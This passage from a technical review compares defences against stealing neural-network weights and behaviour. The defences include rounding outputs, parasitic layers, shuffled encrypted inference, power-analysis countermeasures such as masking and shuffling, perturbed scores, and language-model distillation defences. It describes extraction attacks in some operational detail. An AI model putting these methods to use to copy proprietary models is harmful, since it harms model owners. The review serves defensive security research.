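The experiments stopped at first-layer signatures and did not recover signs or later layers. But TraintoDefend relies on the first layer to protect the rest, and attackers already have methods for the remaining steps. There is little reason to expect the defence to hold against a full attack when a service returns exact outputs.

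Hardening might still help when combined with coarser outputs. Rounding forces the attacker to take larger steps, which more often cross two creases when neurons are alike. The SimBreak tests excluded altered outputs, so this remains a guess.

### Rounding the output

Rounding alone stops the 2020 attack. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a course report from spring 2026, three MIT students, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, rounded each output to a multiple of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. The original attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion, which honest users would not notice.

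The students then adapted the attack to measure slopes over much wider intervals by counting how many rounding steps the output climbs. If the output climbs 64 steps, rounding can shift the count by at most one, so the slope is accurate to about 1.5%. The interval must still fit inside one flat piece of the surface, and when the rounding is coarse enough, any interval that contains many steps also crosses a crease.

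They tried this on two networks with one hidden layer, training each three times. The new attack succeeded in all six cases at 20 bits, in five at 18 bits, in one at 16 bits and in none below that. Their test for success was generous, since it accepted an average error of up to half the typical size of the output. They concluded that rounding to 8 bits is safe and adds about 0.1% error to each answer. But in a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the attack also worked at 8 bits, with an error of about 11%, so 8-bit rounding may not protect deeper networks.

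Rounding did increase the number of queries the attack needed. On a network with about 3,300 parameters, the new attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and produced a copy with a 12% error. Carlini and colleagues had needed only 370,000 queries for a near-perfect copy of a slightly larger network with exact outputs. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, 7.7 million queries would take 21 years, so the students suggest combining rounding with query limits.

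Rounding protects a model less when the service returns several numbers. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) improved their estimates at 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit precision by using all of a network's outputs together instead of one at a time.

### Adding decoy creases

*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposed a defence against these attacks before TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu describe as the first. The defence inserts small "parasitic" networks between the layers of the original model. Each one takes some of the values from the previous layer and passes them on almost unchanged, so the model's predictions stay nearly the same. But the parasitic neurons add creases, which the attacker has to separate from those of the original neurons.

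A parasitic network that copied its input perfectly would be useless, because training tends to place its creases far from the inputs or almost on top of existing creases, where the attacker could ignore them. Chabanne and colleagues therefore train the network to reproduce its input plus random noise, which pushes the creases into places where the attacker will encounter them. They also suggest changing the parasitic networks between queries.

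The parasitic layers take time to run, unlike TraintoDefend's penalty, and it is unclear how much they would slow an adaptive attacker. The standard attack already has to separate creases from different layers, and someone who wants a working copy could recover the parasitic layers along with the others. Changing the parasitic layers between queries looks more promising, because observations from different queries might no longer be consistent. Chabanne and colleagues judged the protection by its effect on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a model. This measures resistance to extraction only indirectly, and SimBreak is a good reason to test it directly.

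### Encrypted inference can expose more than it hides

Many secure inference systems use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Steps such as ReLU are slow under encryption, so hybrid schemes let the server handle the linear steps and involve the client in the rest. This gives the client access to the middle of the network, which an ordinary service does not allow.

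*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) attacks hybrids in which the client and server each hold a random-looking share of every intermediate value, and the two shares add up to the true value. A client who adds 5 to one share raises the true value by 5, and the encryption prevents the server from noticing.

The attacker begins at a point where two labels are tied, so almost any change will alter the answer. Suppose a neuron's input there is −3. ReLU turns this into zero, and adding up to 3 makes no difference. Once the attacker adds more than 3, the neuron switches on and the tie breaks, which reveals the hidden value. A similar method works for neurons already on. Once the attacker knows the values on both sides of a linear step, they can solve simple equations for the weights.

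The attacker can do this in any layer without first solving the earlier ones, so errors do not build up with depth. Chen and Fan tested the attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, using only hard labels. It took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, with an average error below 0.03%. The same network would be far harder to extract from an ordinary hard-label service, where the attacker could not reach its intermediate values, so in this case the encryption that protected the client's data made the model easier to copy.

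Extracting the whole network would take about 536 million queries, or almost 18 months at a million queries a day, so a query limit would still be a serious obstacle. Chen and Fan also point to protocols that detect when a client tampers with its shares, and to schemes that give the client no access to the calculation. Detecting tampering adds considerable communication and computation. Chen and Fan expect that shuffling the values in each layer would make the attack harder only by a constant factor.

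Later schemes still relied on shuffling. In SAFHIRE (2025), the client decrypts each layer's output, applies ReLU and sends the result back encrypted. The server shuffles the order of the outputs to hide the weights. The SAFHIRE paper argued that this shuffling, together with the small random noise that encryption adds, provides differential privacy.

Kim and Lee showed in September 2026 that this does not protect the model. If the client sends an input with 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, the server returns one column of the layer's weight matrix, plus any biases, in shuffled order. The client can remove the noise, because an honest client must be able to do so too. For example, if all values are multiples of 0.25 and the client receives 0.81, 0.46 and −0.20, rounding gives the exact values 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25, though their order remains unknown. Differential privacy does not help, because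 it limits how well an observer can tell apart two inputs, not two models.

Attacking a layer with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. For a ResNet-20 with 0.27 million parameters and 21 linear layers, Kim and Lee recovered every column's values without error in 5,712 queries. Drawing a new order for every query made no difference. They got the same result in simulations on larger image models, including one with 86 million parameters.

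An attacker who has these values does not yet have a working copy, because they still lack the order within each column. However, the values can identify a model. Kim and Lee used them to tell 20 separately trained networks apart and to match 15 fine-tuned versions to their parent models. They also report that the leaked values raised the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the victim's answers by up to 3.1 percentage points. But in a control test with 5,000 queries, values from an unrelated network gave most of the same gain, so little of it depended on the victim's own values.

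Adding more noise does not fix the scheme. With noise at 100 times the level that decryption can tolerate, the ResNet-20 networks kept their accuracy of about 82%, and Kim and Lee still identified all 20 networks. At 1,000 times that level, identification fell to chance, but accuracy dropped to 59%. The attack does not apply to every scheme that shuffles values. In some similar systems, the client never sees a shuffled layer output, and a server could also require proof that each input is well formed.

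### From small networks to large models

The number of queries per parameter varies enormously with what the attacker can see.

| Experiment | What the attacker could see or change | Network | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One exact output | Fully connected, 100,480 parameters | 30 |
| Noman and colleagues | One output rounded to 18 bits | Fully connected, about 3,300 parameters | 3,700, for a rough copy |
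| Chen and Fan | The label, with control of intermediate values | ResNet-18, 11.7 million parameters | 46 |
| Kim and Lee | Shuffled outputs of every layer | ResNet-20, 0.27 million parameters | 0.02, for unordered values |

The table includes the larger networks because a protocol exposed their intermediate values. Attackers who see only final answers have mostly worked on small, fully connected networks, and several obstacles make it harder to extend their methods to a large commercial model. Neurons that rarely switch become harder to handle with depth, and neurons that are off hide information. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, Biswas and colleagues recovered no neurons with ReLU, even with privileged access, but recovered between 51 and 57 with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through. Language models also take words or word fragments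 as input, so an attacker cannot move gradually from one word to another in search of a crease.

Researchers have overcome some of the earlier obstacles to these attacks. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2020 that an activation function without linear pieces would stop their attack, and Kurian and Aysu wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated such attacks on convolutional networks or language models. The SimBreak paper cites attacks from 2026 on other activation functions, on convolutional networks and on the attention mechanism used in language models. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

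Small experiments are better at showing that a defence fails than at showing that it works. SimBreak worked because exact outputs reveal small differences between weights, and a larger network would not change that by itself. Large models that nobody has extracted may be protected by obstacles that attackers have not yet tried hard to remove.

For now, cost is a more dependable obstacle than hardening. At 30 queries per parameter, extracting a model with a billion parameters would take 30 billion queries, or $3 million at $0.0001 each, even if the attack worked at that size. Most attackers would find it cheaper to train a surrogate. Hardening is more relevant to small models that return precise numbers, where parameter recovery is already practical. Even for these models, there is currently better evidence for rounding outputs and limiting queries than for training the neurons to be alike.

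## Measurements of physical leakage and its countermeasures

Hardening a model or restricting its answers does not stop an attacker from measuring the power a chip uses, or the signal it gives off, while computing with the weights. Researchers have used such leakage to recover cryptographic keys since the 1990s, and they now use it to recover neural network weights.

### How recordings reveal a weight

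A small example shows how correlation power analysis, the usual method, picks out a weight. Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight, and storing the result takes more power when its binary form contains more ones. The attacker records the power for inputs of 1, 5, 7 and 10 and works out how many ones each possible weight would produce. The power figures here are illustrative:

| Input | Recorded power | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if the weight is 4 | Ones if the weight is 6 |
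|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Correlation with the recordings** | | **0.99** | **0.51** | **0.99** |

Multiplying the input 5 by a weight of 3 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary, so the attacker predicts four ones. The predictions for 3 match the recordings much better than the predictions for 4 do. But a weight of 6 matches just as well as 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many are ones.

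To tell 3 from 6, the attacker looks at the next step, when the chip adds a second product to the first and overwrites the stored result. The two guesses lead to sums that differ by more than a shift. Attackers usually predict how many bits flip when the new sum replaces the old one. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) found that the first multiplication on a test chip did not reveal its weight, because loading the next input masked its signal. The following step revealed the first two weights together, after about 20,000 recordings.

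Once the attacker has one weight, they can use it to predict the next sum and find the next weight, then continue layer by layer as in a cryptanalytic attack.

An attacker who can buy and program an identical chip needs far fewer recordings from the target. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) first made 50,000 recordings of a small embedded processor running networks with known weights, and used them to learn how the result of a multiplication affects the power signal. They then recovered one unknown 32-bit weight exactly, with a 99% success rate from 171 recordings. The conditions were favourable because they used the same board for both stages and attacked only the first weight in the network.

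### From one weight to a whole network

Recovering a whole trained network is much harder than recovering a few weights. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker whose recordings contain no noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to find the key of AES, a standard cipher. But 150,000 recordings were not enough to recover every weight exactly in an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights.

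Rounding causes much of the difficulty. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the sum stays at 8. A slightly different weight that gives a product of 0.002 also leaves it at 8, so both guesses predict the same power use. Later layers are also harder to attack because their values vary less, which leaves the attacker less variation to correlate with power use.

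Rounding also makes small errors harmless, which helps an attacker who only wants a working copy. With 5,000 noise-free recordings, Qaiss and colleagues made a copy of the eight-layer network as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network took 20,000 recordings. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough, and analysing them cost more than $5,000 in computing.

Noise makes weights harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the noise level of an earlier attack on a graphics processor and tried to extract a trained image classifier. After 12.24 million recordings, they had recovered 34% of the weights in the first layer and under 2% of those in the second. At the same noise level, they recovered 86% of the first layer when the network had random weights and the attacker already knew the correct earlier weights. Many published attacks were tested under similarly easy conditions,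 so their results overstate what an attacker could extract from a real product.

Measuring the hardware can help an attacker train a surrogate even if it recovers only part of the model. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, trained the rest from scratch, and needed less training data to match the original's accuracy.

### Holding the device, standing nearby or sharing a server

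An attacker who holds the device can place a probe directly over the chip and take as many recordings as they like. An attacker nearby has to use an antenna, which picks up a much weaker signal. A customer who shares a server with the victim can only run software there, but may be able to read the processor's power counters as well as measure timing and cache use. Attackers have used such counters to work out a model's architecture, but Qaiss and colleagues think the readings may be too coarse to reveal weights.

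In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked graphics processors both with a probe and from a distance. The probe attack was on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded Nvidia computer with exposed silicon. It targeted the Tensor Cores, the units that speed up matrix multiplication and perform most of the computation in language models. Earlier attacks on graphics processors had targeted only the general-purpose units.

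These processors run threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group use the same weight at the same moment on different inputs. Horvath and colleagues therefore added up the predicted bit flips for 16 results at once, whereas earlier attackers had predicted them for only one. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of recordings as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, but both are well below the millions needed for the previous attack. By combining three moments at which the chip used the same weight, they recovered one weight with just over 10,000 recordings.

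The attack was easier because the weights were 8-bit integers, which avoid the rounding problems of 16-bit fractions. Horvath and colleagues also set three of every four inputs to zero, so that each result depended on a single weight. Without control of the inputs, they would probably have needed more recordings.

Their long-distance test used an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The antenna stood 100 cm away behind glass. They made two million recordings and tried to find three weights, each from a different matrix in the first layer. For each weight, they assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

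Language models accept only words, so the attacker cannot choose the numbers in the first multiplication. This hinders both this attack and cryptanalytic ones. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that the long-distance attack is not yet practical. They see more promise in attacking fine-tuned versions of public models, where an attacker might need only the small set of weights the owner has added.

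### Masking

Suppose a chip masks a weight of 7 by splitting it into two random shares, and works with remainders after division by 256. On one run it might store 7 as 200 and 63, which add to 263 and leave a remainder of 7. On the next run it might use 31 and 232. The chip multiplies both shares by the input and keeps the products apart, so no single moment in the recording depends on the weight.

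Masking is the only countermeasure here that comes with a security proof, but with two shares the proof covers only an attacker who looks at one moment in each recording. An attacker who combines the moments at which the chip handles each share can still learn about the weight. Using more shares makes this harder but requires much more computation. When a weight and its input are both split into n shares, the chip has to multiply every share of one by every share of the other, which takes n² multiplications, or four for two shares and nine for three. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) also describes the overhead of masking as quadratic. ReLU adds to the overhead because the chip has to find out whether a value is negative without putting its shares together.

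*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič et al., 2025) summarises the overhead of several masked designs. An early one took twice as long as the unprotected version and used 2.7 times as many look-up tables, the basic logic blocks of a programmable chip. A later design that masked the entire network took up 5.9 times the area. The paper puts that design's running time at 3.5 times the original, whereas *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) reports an increase of only 3.5%. Both papers give the same figure for area, which is a serious burden for a small device whichever running time is correct.

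A proof also covers only the leakage that its authors thought of. Puškáč and colleagues note that researchers broke one masked design by exploiting changes in its power use caused by heat.

### Shuffling

Shuffling puts a set of calculations in a new random order each time the model runs, so the attacker doesn't know which calculation a given moment in the recording belongs to. With n calculations, the one the attacker wants falls at any particular moment on average in one run out of n, which divides the correlation by n. The number of recordings needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so it rises by a factor of about n².

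Suppose recovering an unprotected weight takes 300 recordings and the chip shuffles the order of 64 multiplications. The attacker would then need about 64² × 300, or 1.2 million, recordings. At ten recordings a second, that would take 34 hours per weight instead of 30 seconds. Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate of 47 million recordings for a shuffled network with only 35 neurons.

An adaptive attacker can do better by adding up the power over all 64 moments. The sum always includes the right multiplication, plus the noise from the other 63. If that noise is independent and about equally strong each time, the correlation falls by a factor of 8, the square root of 64. The attacker would then need only 64 times as many recordings, or 19,200. The n² rule is therefore a guide to how well shuffling resists a simple attack, but an adaptive attack may need fewer recordings than it predicts.

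The program that chooses the random order can also leak. Most software uses the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with one at a random position. To choose one of seven positions, it divides a random number by seven and takes the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues showed that the power used by this division reveals the numbers involved. An attacker can then work out the order and put the pieces of each recording back in sequence.

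Puškáč and colleagues disguise the division. Suppose the random number is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by seven. Their program first multiplies 10 by a secret number, say 3, and divides the result, 30, by seven, which leaves a remainder of 2. It then multiplies 2 by another secret number, 5, and reduces the result, 10, to 3 by repeatedly subtracting seven. The two secret numbers cancel because their product, 15, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by seven. The program also adds a random multiple of seven before the division, which hides the secret number without changing the remainder.

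They tested this on a small network that shuffles seven multiplications at a time. Without shuffling, the attack recovered a weight after a few hundred recordings. With shuffling, it found only the weight's sign, even after 50,000. Under the n² rule, the attack should need 49 times as many recordings, or about 10,000 to 30,000 if "a few hundred" means 200 to 600, so the defence did slightly better than expected against this attack. The protected network took 4% to 10% longer to run.

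However, Puškáč and colleagues relied on a mathematical argument to rule out attacks on the disguised division itself, and the argument may have a gap. They accept that an attacker can see the remainder of 2, which changes from run to run. The chip then multiplies this remainder by a secret that apparently stays the same. Correlation analysis requires a known, varying input and a fixed secret, so an attacker might be able to recover the secret and then the order.

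ShuffleV does the shuffling in hardware. The processor holds the next few instructions in a buffer and picks one at random from those that do not depend on an unfinished result. This works for any program without changes to the software. The processor can also insert dummy instructions, which do nothing useful. Narkthong and colleagues attacked a calculation with five weights on several versions of the processor:

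| Protection | Recordings needed | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 to 670 per weight | None |
| Dummy instructions on an existing secure processor | 10,000 to 37,000 per weight | 37.5% |
| ShuffleV, buffer of four instructions | 45,000 to 130,000 to narrow each of the first four weights to five candidates; fifth weight not found after a million | 13.7% |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | No weights found after a million | 41.8% |

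The early weights were easier to attack because a signal marked the start of the calculation in each recording, and little shuffling could happen so soon after it. A real attacker might not have such a signal. On six full-sized image networks, shuffling alone increased the running time by 9% to 13%, and the test system used about 23% more logic.

Dummy instructions helped less than one might expect given their overhead. They vary the length of each run, but Narkthong and colleagues got around this by keeping only recordings of similar length. The attack on the strongest version failed with a million recordings, which is encouraging, though someone may still find a similar way to align them.

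### How Double Strike broke MACPruning

Most countermeasures slow a model down, but MACPruning, proposed by Ding and colleagues in 2025, skips some of the model's calculations. It sorts the pixels of an input image into important and unimportant ones. The chip processes every important pixel but skips each unimportant one with some probability, such as one half. This reduces accuracy only slightly, and the attacker no longer knows when a calculation happens or which earlier products are in the running sum. In theory, the number of recordings an attacker needs grows exponentially.

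Casalino and colleagues noticed that the recording reveals how the program handles each pixel. Important pixels, unimportant pixels that the chip processes and unimportant pixels that it skips each produce a pattern with its own length and shape. An attacker can therefore label every section of a recording, extract those for important pixels and join them. The result looks like a recording of an unprotected chip, and ordinary correlation analysis works on it.

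Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version and ran it on a common embedded processor. They targeted 25 important weights, using 50,000 recordings. An ordinary attack recovered three, and the new method recovered 24. The attack on the unprotected chip had also failed to recover the remaining weight. They also recovered all ten of the unimportant weights they tried, because the processor still leaked information about one weight while working on the next. In each case, they assumed the attacker already knew the earlier weights.

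Casalino and colleagues argue that better programming would not make the idea work. Even if important and unimportant pixels looked the same when processed, the attacker could still see which calculations the chip skips, and it never skips the important ones. If the chip skips an unimportant calculation half the time at random, the chance of that calculation appearing in 20 runs in a row is less than one in a million. A few dozen recordings would be enough to identify the important weights, provided the attacker can read the patterns reliably.

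### Protection from parallel hardware

Large accelerators get some protection from doing many calculations at once, because a measurement of the whole chip adds together the power they all use. Brosch and colleagues tested an array of multipliers in which every unit receives the same input but has its own weight. Wrong guesses at a weight began to rank above the correct one at about 15 units in noise-free simulations, and at eight units on a real chip, even with 100,000 recordings.

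Averaging more recordings would not necessarily solve the attacker's problem. Random noise averages out, but the other units process the same input as the target, so their power use also varies with that input, and this variation does not average out.

Brosch and colleagues conclude that masking and shuffling are best suited to accelerators that do fewer than about 15 calculations at once. Accelerators that do more gain little from either defence against an attacker who can only measure the whole chip. Shuffling may not be possible on them, because calculations that happen at the same time have no order to change.

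The protection disappears if the attacker can measure a small part of the chip. In *Kraken*, a probe over one section of the graphics processor was enough for Horvath and colleagues, and parallelism helped their attack. Many results in the Tensor Cores depend on the same weight and different inputs, so each recording contains more information about that weight. In Brosch's array, by contrast, neighbouring units apply different weights to the same input, which hides each weight. A defender therefore needs to know how a chip divides its work as well as how much it does at once.

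### Shielding and secure enclaves

A metal enclosure blocks electromagnetic signals. Horvath and colleagues expect shielding to stop long-distance attacks, even without masking or shuffling, but they did not test this. Shielding protects much less against an attacker who has the device and can open it.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and shuts out other software, including the operating system. A confidential GPU extends this protection to a graphics processor. Before sending the weights, the model's owner can check a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running. These protections help a company that runs its model on rented servers, because neither the server's operator nor another customer can read the weights directly from memory. Encrypting data as it enters and leaves the chip takes time, so the slowdown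 depends on how much data the model moves.

Enclaves mainly defend against software attacks. The processor still has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so it can leak like any other chip. Someone with access to the machine may also be able to tap the connection between the processor and its memory. None of the experiments above attacked an enclave or a confidential GPU, so the number of recordings they used does not show how well one would resist such an attack. A company that distrusts the people who run the building would also need physical security.

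### Embedded chips, phones and data centres

The case for countermeasures is strongest for small embedded chips. They do few calculations at once, their buyers can open them, and an attacker may need only a few hundred recordings per weight. Shuffling adds 4% to 13% to running time, which is acceptable for many of these devices. Masking offers more assurance, but a masked design takes up several times the area, which may only be justified for a valuable model.

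Phones are harder to judge because none of these experiments used one. A phone's owner can also be the attacker, with unlimited time to work on it. The nearest evidence comes from the Jetson, where Horvath and colleagues recovered one layer of a tiny network under conditions that helped the attacker. A deeper model with 16-bit weights running on a phone would probably be much harder to copy completely, though an attacker might still get its first few layers.

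In a data centre, the attacker would usually have to be an insider. Putting a probe on a large graphics processor requires removing its cooler, and Horvath and colleagues warn that the processor might then overheat and shut down. Measuring with an antenna avoids this problem but has not yet recovered a useful number of weights. Anyone who can query the same model can try to train a surrogate without any measuring equipment, so physical measurement is unlikely to be the cheapest way to copy it.

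## Experiments on restricting answers and limiting queries

Restricting answers and limiting queries are the defences that can hinder an attacker who trains a surrogate model on a service's answers. Researchers have tested many versions of each, mostly one at a time.

### Truncating, rounding and altering scores

The photograph that a classifier scored as 0.67 cat, 0.24 dog and 0.09 horse illustrates three ways to restrict answers. A service can truncate its answer, returning only the top few scores or, at the extreme, the hard label "cat". It can round the scores to one decimal place, returning 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It can also perturb the scores, deliberately changing them, usually without changing which class comes first. For example, it might return 0.67 cat, 0.09 dog and 0.24 horse, and a surrogate trained on that answer would learn that this cat looks more like a horse than a dog.

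An attacker who knows that the service swaps the lower two scores can swap them back. Tang and colleagues built a general version of this attack to test their defence, ModelGuard. The attacker runs the defence on many invented sets of scores and records the results. When an altered answer arrives, the attacker averages all the originals that could have produced it. This undoes a swap completely, because only one original fits. It works fairly well on rounded scores, because the originals that fit are close together. It recovers little from a hard label, because any scores with "cat" on top would fit.

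Tang and colleagues tried this and several other attacks on four image classifiers. The attacker sent 50,000 images from an unrelated collection and trained a surrogate with the victim's architecture. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy for two of the classifiers, one that recognises 200 species of bird and one that recognises ten kinds of object. The "direct" attack trains on the answers as received, and the "best" attack is whichever did best against each defence. ModelGuard-W is a simpler variant of ModelGuard-S that picks misleading scores on the assumption that the attacker won't try to undo them.

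| Defence | Birds, direct attack | Birds, best attack | Objects, direct attack | Objects, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 63.3% | 66.3% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 67.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 55.6% | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Hard labels only | 49.1% | 53.3% | 83.5% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard-W looks like the strongest defence until the attacker adapts, and then it is one of the weakest on the bird classifier. The lookup attack may slightly overstate this weakness because Tang and colleagues, to save computing, filled the table with scores close to the true ones, which a real attacker would not know. But even without the lookup, training on the top class alone gave a 49.1% surrogate.

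ModelGuard-S protected the bird classifier almost as well as hard labels did, while still giving some information about the other classes. Both leave the top class unchanged, so they disadvantage only customers who use the scores, for instance to spot inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. Tang and colleagues measure this distortion by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the scores in an answer, which can come to at most 2. They capped this total at 1 for ModelGuard-S, whereas it reached 1.99 for hard labels.

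None of these defences did much to protect the ten-class model. The best surrogate lost at most 2.5 percentage points, probably because an answer with only nine losing classes contains less information to withhold.

### Making the answers harmful to learn from

QUEEN limits how many unaltered answers a client gets in each class and tries to make the attacker's surrogate worse once the client passes the limit. Chen and colleagues train several stand-in models to estimate what the surrogate would output at that point. Suppose the stand-ins give "cat" a probability of 0.5 and the true score is 0.6. Training on the true score would push the surrogate up by 0.1. QUEEN doubles the stand-ins' figure and subtracts the true score, which gives 0.4, so training pushes the surrogate down by 0.1 instead. It then adjusts the scores so that none is negative and they add up to one.

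On the same ten kinds of object, a surrogate trained directly on QUEEN's answers scored 10%, no better than guessing. The lookup attack raised that to 84.2%, compared with 87.4% without a defence. Even an attacker who kept only the top class got 81.2%. QUEEN sometimes changes the top class too, so the protected model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.0%. Against the best attack, QUEEN therefore lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 3.2 points and the protected model's by 2.7, which increased the error rate for honest users by more than a third.

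Chen and colleagues rank QUEEN above ModelGuard, but they compared it with ModelGuard-W, the variant that does not account for adaptive attackers. A comparison with ModelGuard-S would have been more informative.

Many defences, including QUEEN, treat queries differently if they look unlike the model's training data. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that an attacker with plenty of public data can send queries that look normal. Their defence therefore treats every query alike. The owner trains a replacement for the original model while a simulated attacker tries to copy the replacement using cropped, rotated or recoloured training images. The replacement learns to agree with the original on unaltered images and to disagree with the simulated copy on altered ones. The owner trains three such replacements with different architectures, and the service returns the average of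 their probabilities.

One attack that generates its own images made an 87.4% accurate copy of the unprotected ten-class model using 20 million queries. Against MISLEADER, its copy was only 40.7% accurate. MISLEADER also reduced the accuracy of a copy made with real images from 85.4% to 54.9%. The protected service was slightly more accurate for honest users than the original (95.5% against 94.9%), but it has to run three models for every query.

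The results for hard labels are less encouraging. One attack used only the top class and an image generator trained on unrelated pictures. With eight million queries, it made a 71.0% copy of the protected model, compared with 84.7% for the unprotected one. An attacker who receives scores can discard them, so 71.0% is a better guide to MISLEADER's protection than 40.7%. Cheng and colleagues also ran existing attacks without adapting them to the defence. ModelGuard-W and QUEEN both looked far stronger before attackers adapted, and the same may be true of MISLEADER.

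### Nine defences on a language model

A language model returns text, so a service that reveals less must shorten the text or change what it says. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of doing this. The victim, or teacher, was Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters. The student that learned from it was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the same family about half that size.

The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. Jiang saved the answers, applied each defence to them, and trained a new copy of the student on each result. Because every defence started from the same answers, differences between students could come only from the defence or from chance in training and testing.

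Three of the nine configurations had another model paraphrase the answers lightly, moderately or heavily. Three others poisoned the answers, replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones that the teacher wrote on request. One removed the reasoning and left the final answer. The last two cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

Jiang then tested each student on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval+) and 80 conversations that a language model marked out of ten (MT-Bench). To measure how much each defence would worsen the answers customers receive, Jiang applied it to the teacher's answers on the same tests. The last column is calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

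| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78% |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 78% |
| Moderate paraphrasing | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 78% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68% |
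| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 13% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75% |

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers gave almost no protection, and the student trained on the heaviest paraphrases did best at mathematics. Paraphrasing also made the answers worse for customers, because it broke some of the teacher's code and lowered its programming score from 98.8% to between 87% and 90%.

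Poisoning was an even worse trade-off, because with 30% wrong answers the teacher's mathematics score dropped by 18 points and the student's by about one. The student's conversation score fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, but only from 8.20 to 7.63. An attacker could reduce this effect by checking answers and discarding the wrong ones, which is easy for code that comes with tests.

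Most of the differences between students are too small to interpret. One programming problem is worth 0.6 points, so the whole range of code scores, from 89.0% to 93.9%, is a difference of eight problems. Jiang also gives no score for the student before training. It was already a capable model, and if it had little to learn from the teacher about code, no defence could have made much difference to its code score. The attacker used the simplest possible method, asking each question once and training on the answers it received. Defences that failed here would presumably fail against a more careful attacker, but another pair of models might give different results.

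### Removing the reasoning or keeping it private

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly hurt the student, whose mathematics score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. It hurt customers more, since the teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The teacher's drop is odd because the defence deleted the reasoning after the teacher had worked through each problem, so correct answers should have stayed correct. Jiang doesn't explain the drop. The filter may have lost or garbled many of the answers, or the teacher may have had to answer again without reasoning.

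A service that hides its model's reasoning steps from customers would avoid this problem, because the model still writes out the steps and uses them to reach an answer. The answers would be the same, so the service would still score 78.4% on this test. Only customers who want to follow or check the reasoning would lose out.

An attacker copying a model that keeps its reasoning private would also get different training data. If the filter damaged the training answers as much as the test answers, Jiang's student learned mathematics mostly from wrong answers. A student of the private model would see mostly right answers without the steps, and might do considerably better than 31.4%. The attacker could also have the student attempt each problem several times and train it on the attempts that reach the teacher's answer. Jiang suggests a similar attack but did not test it. The 31.4% is therefore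 weak evidence of how well private reasoning would protect a model.

### Rewriting the reasoning

Other methods leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods before presenting its own.

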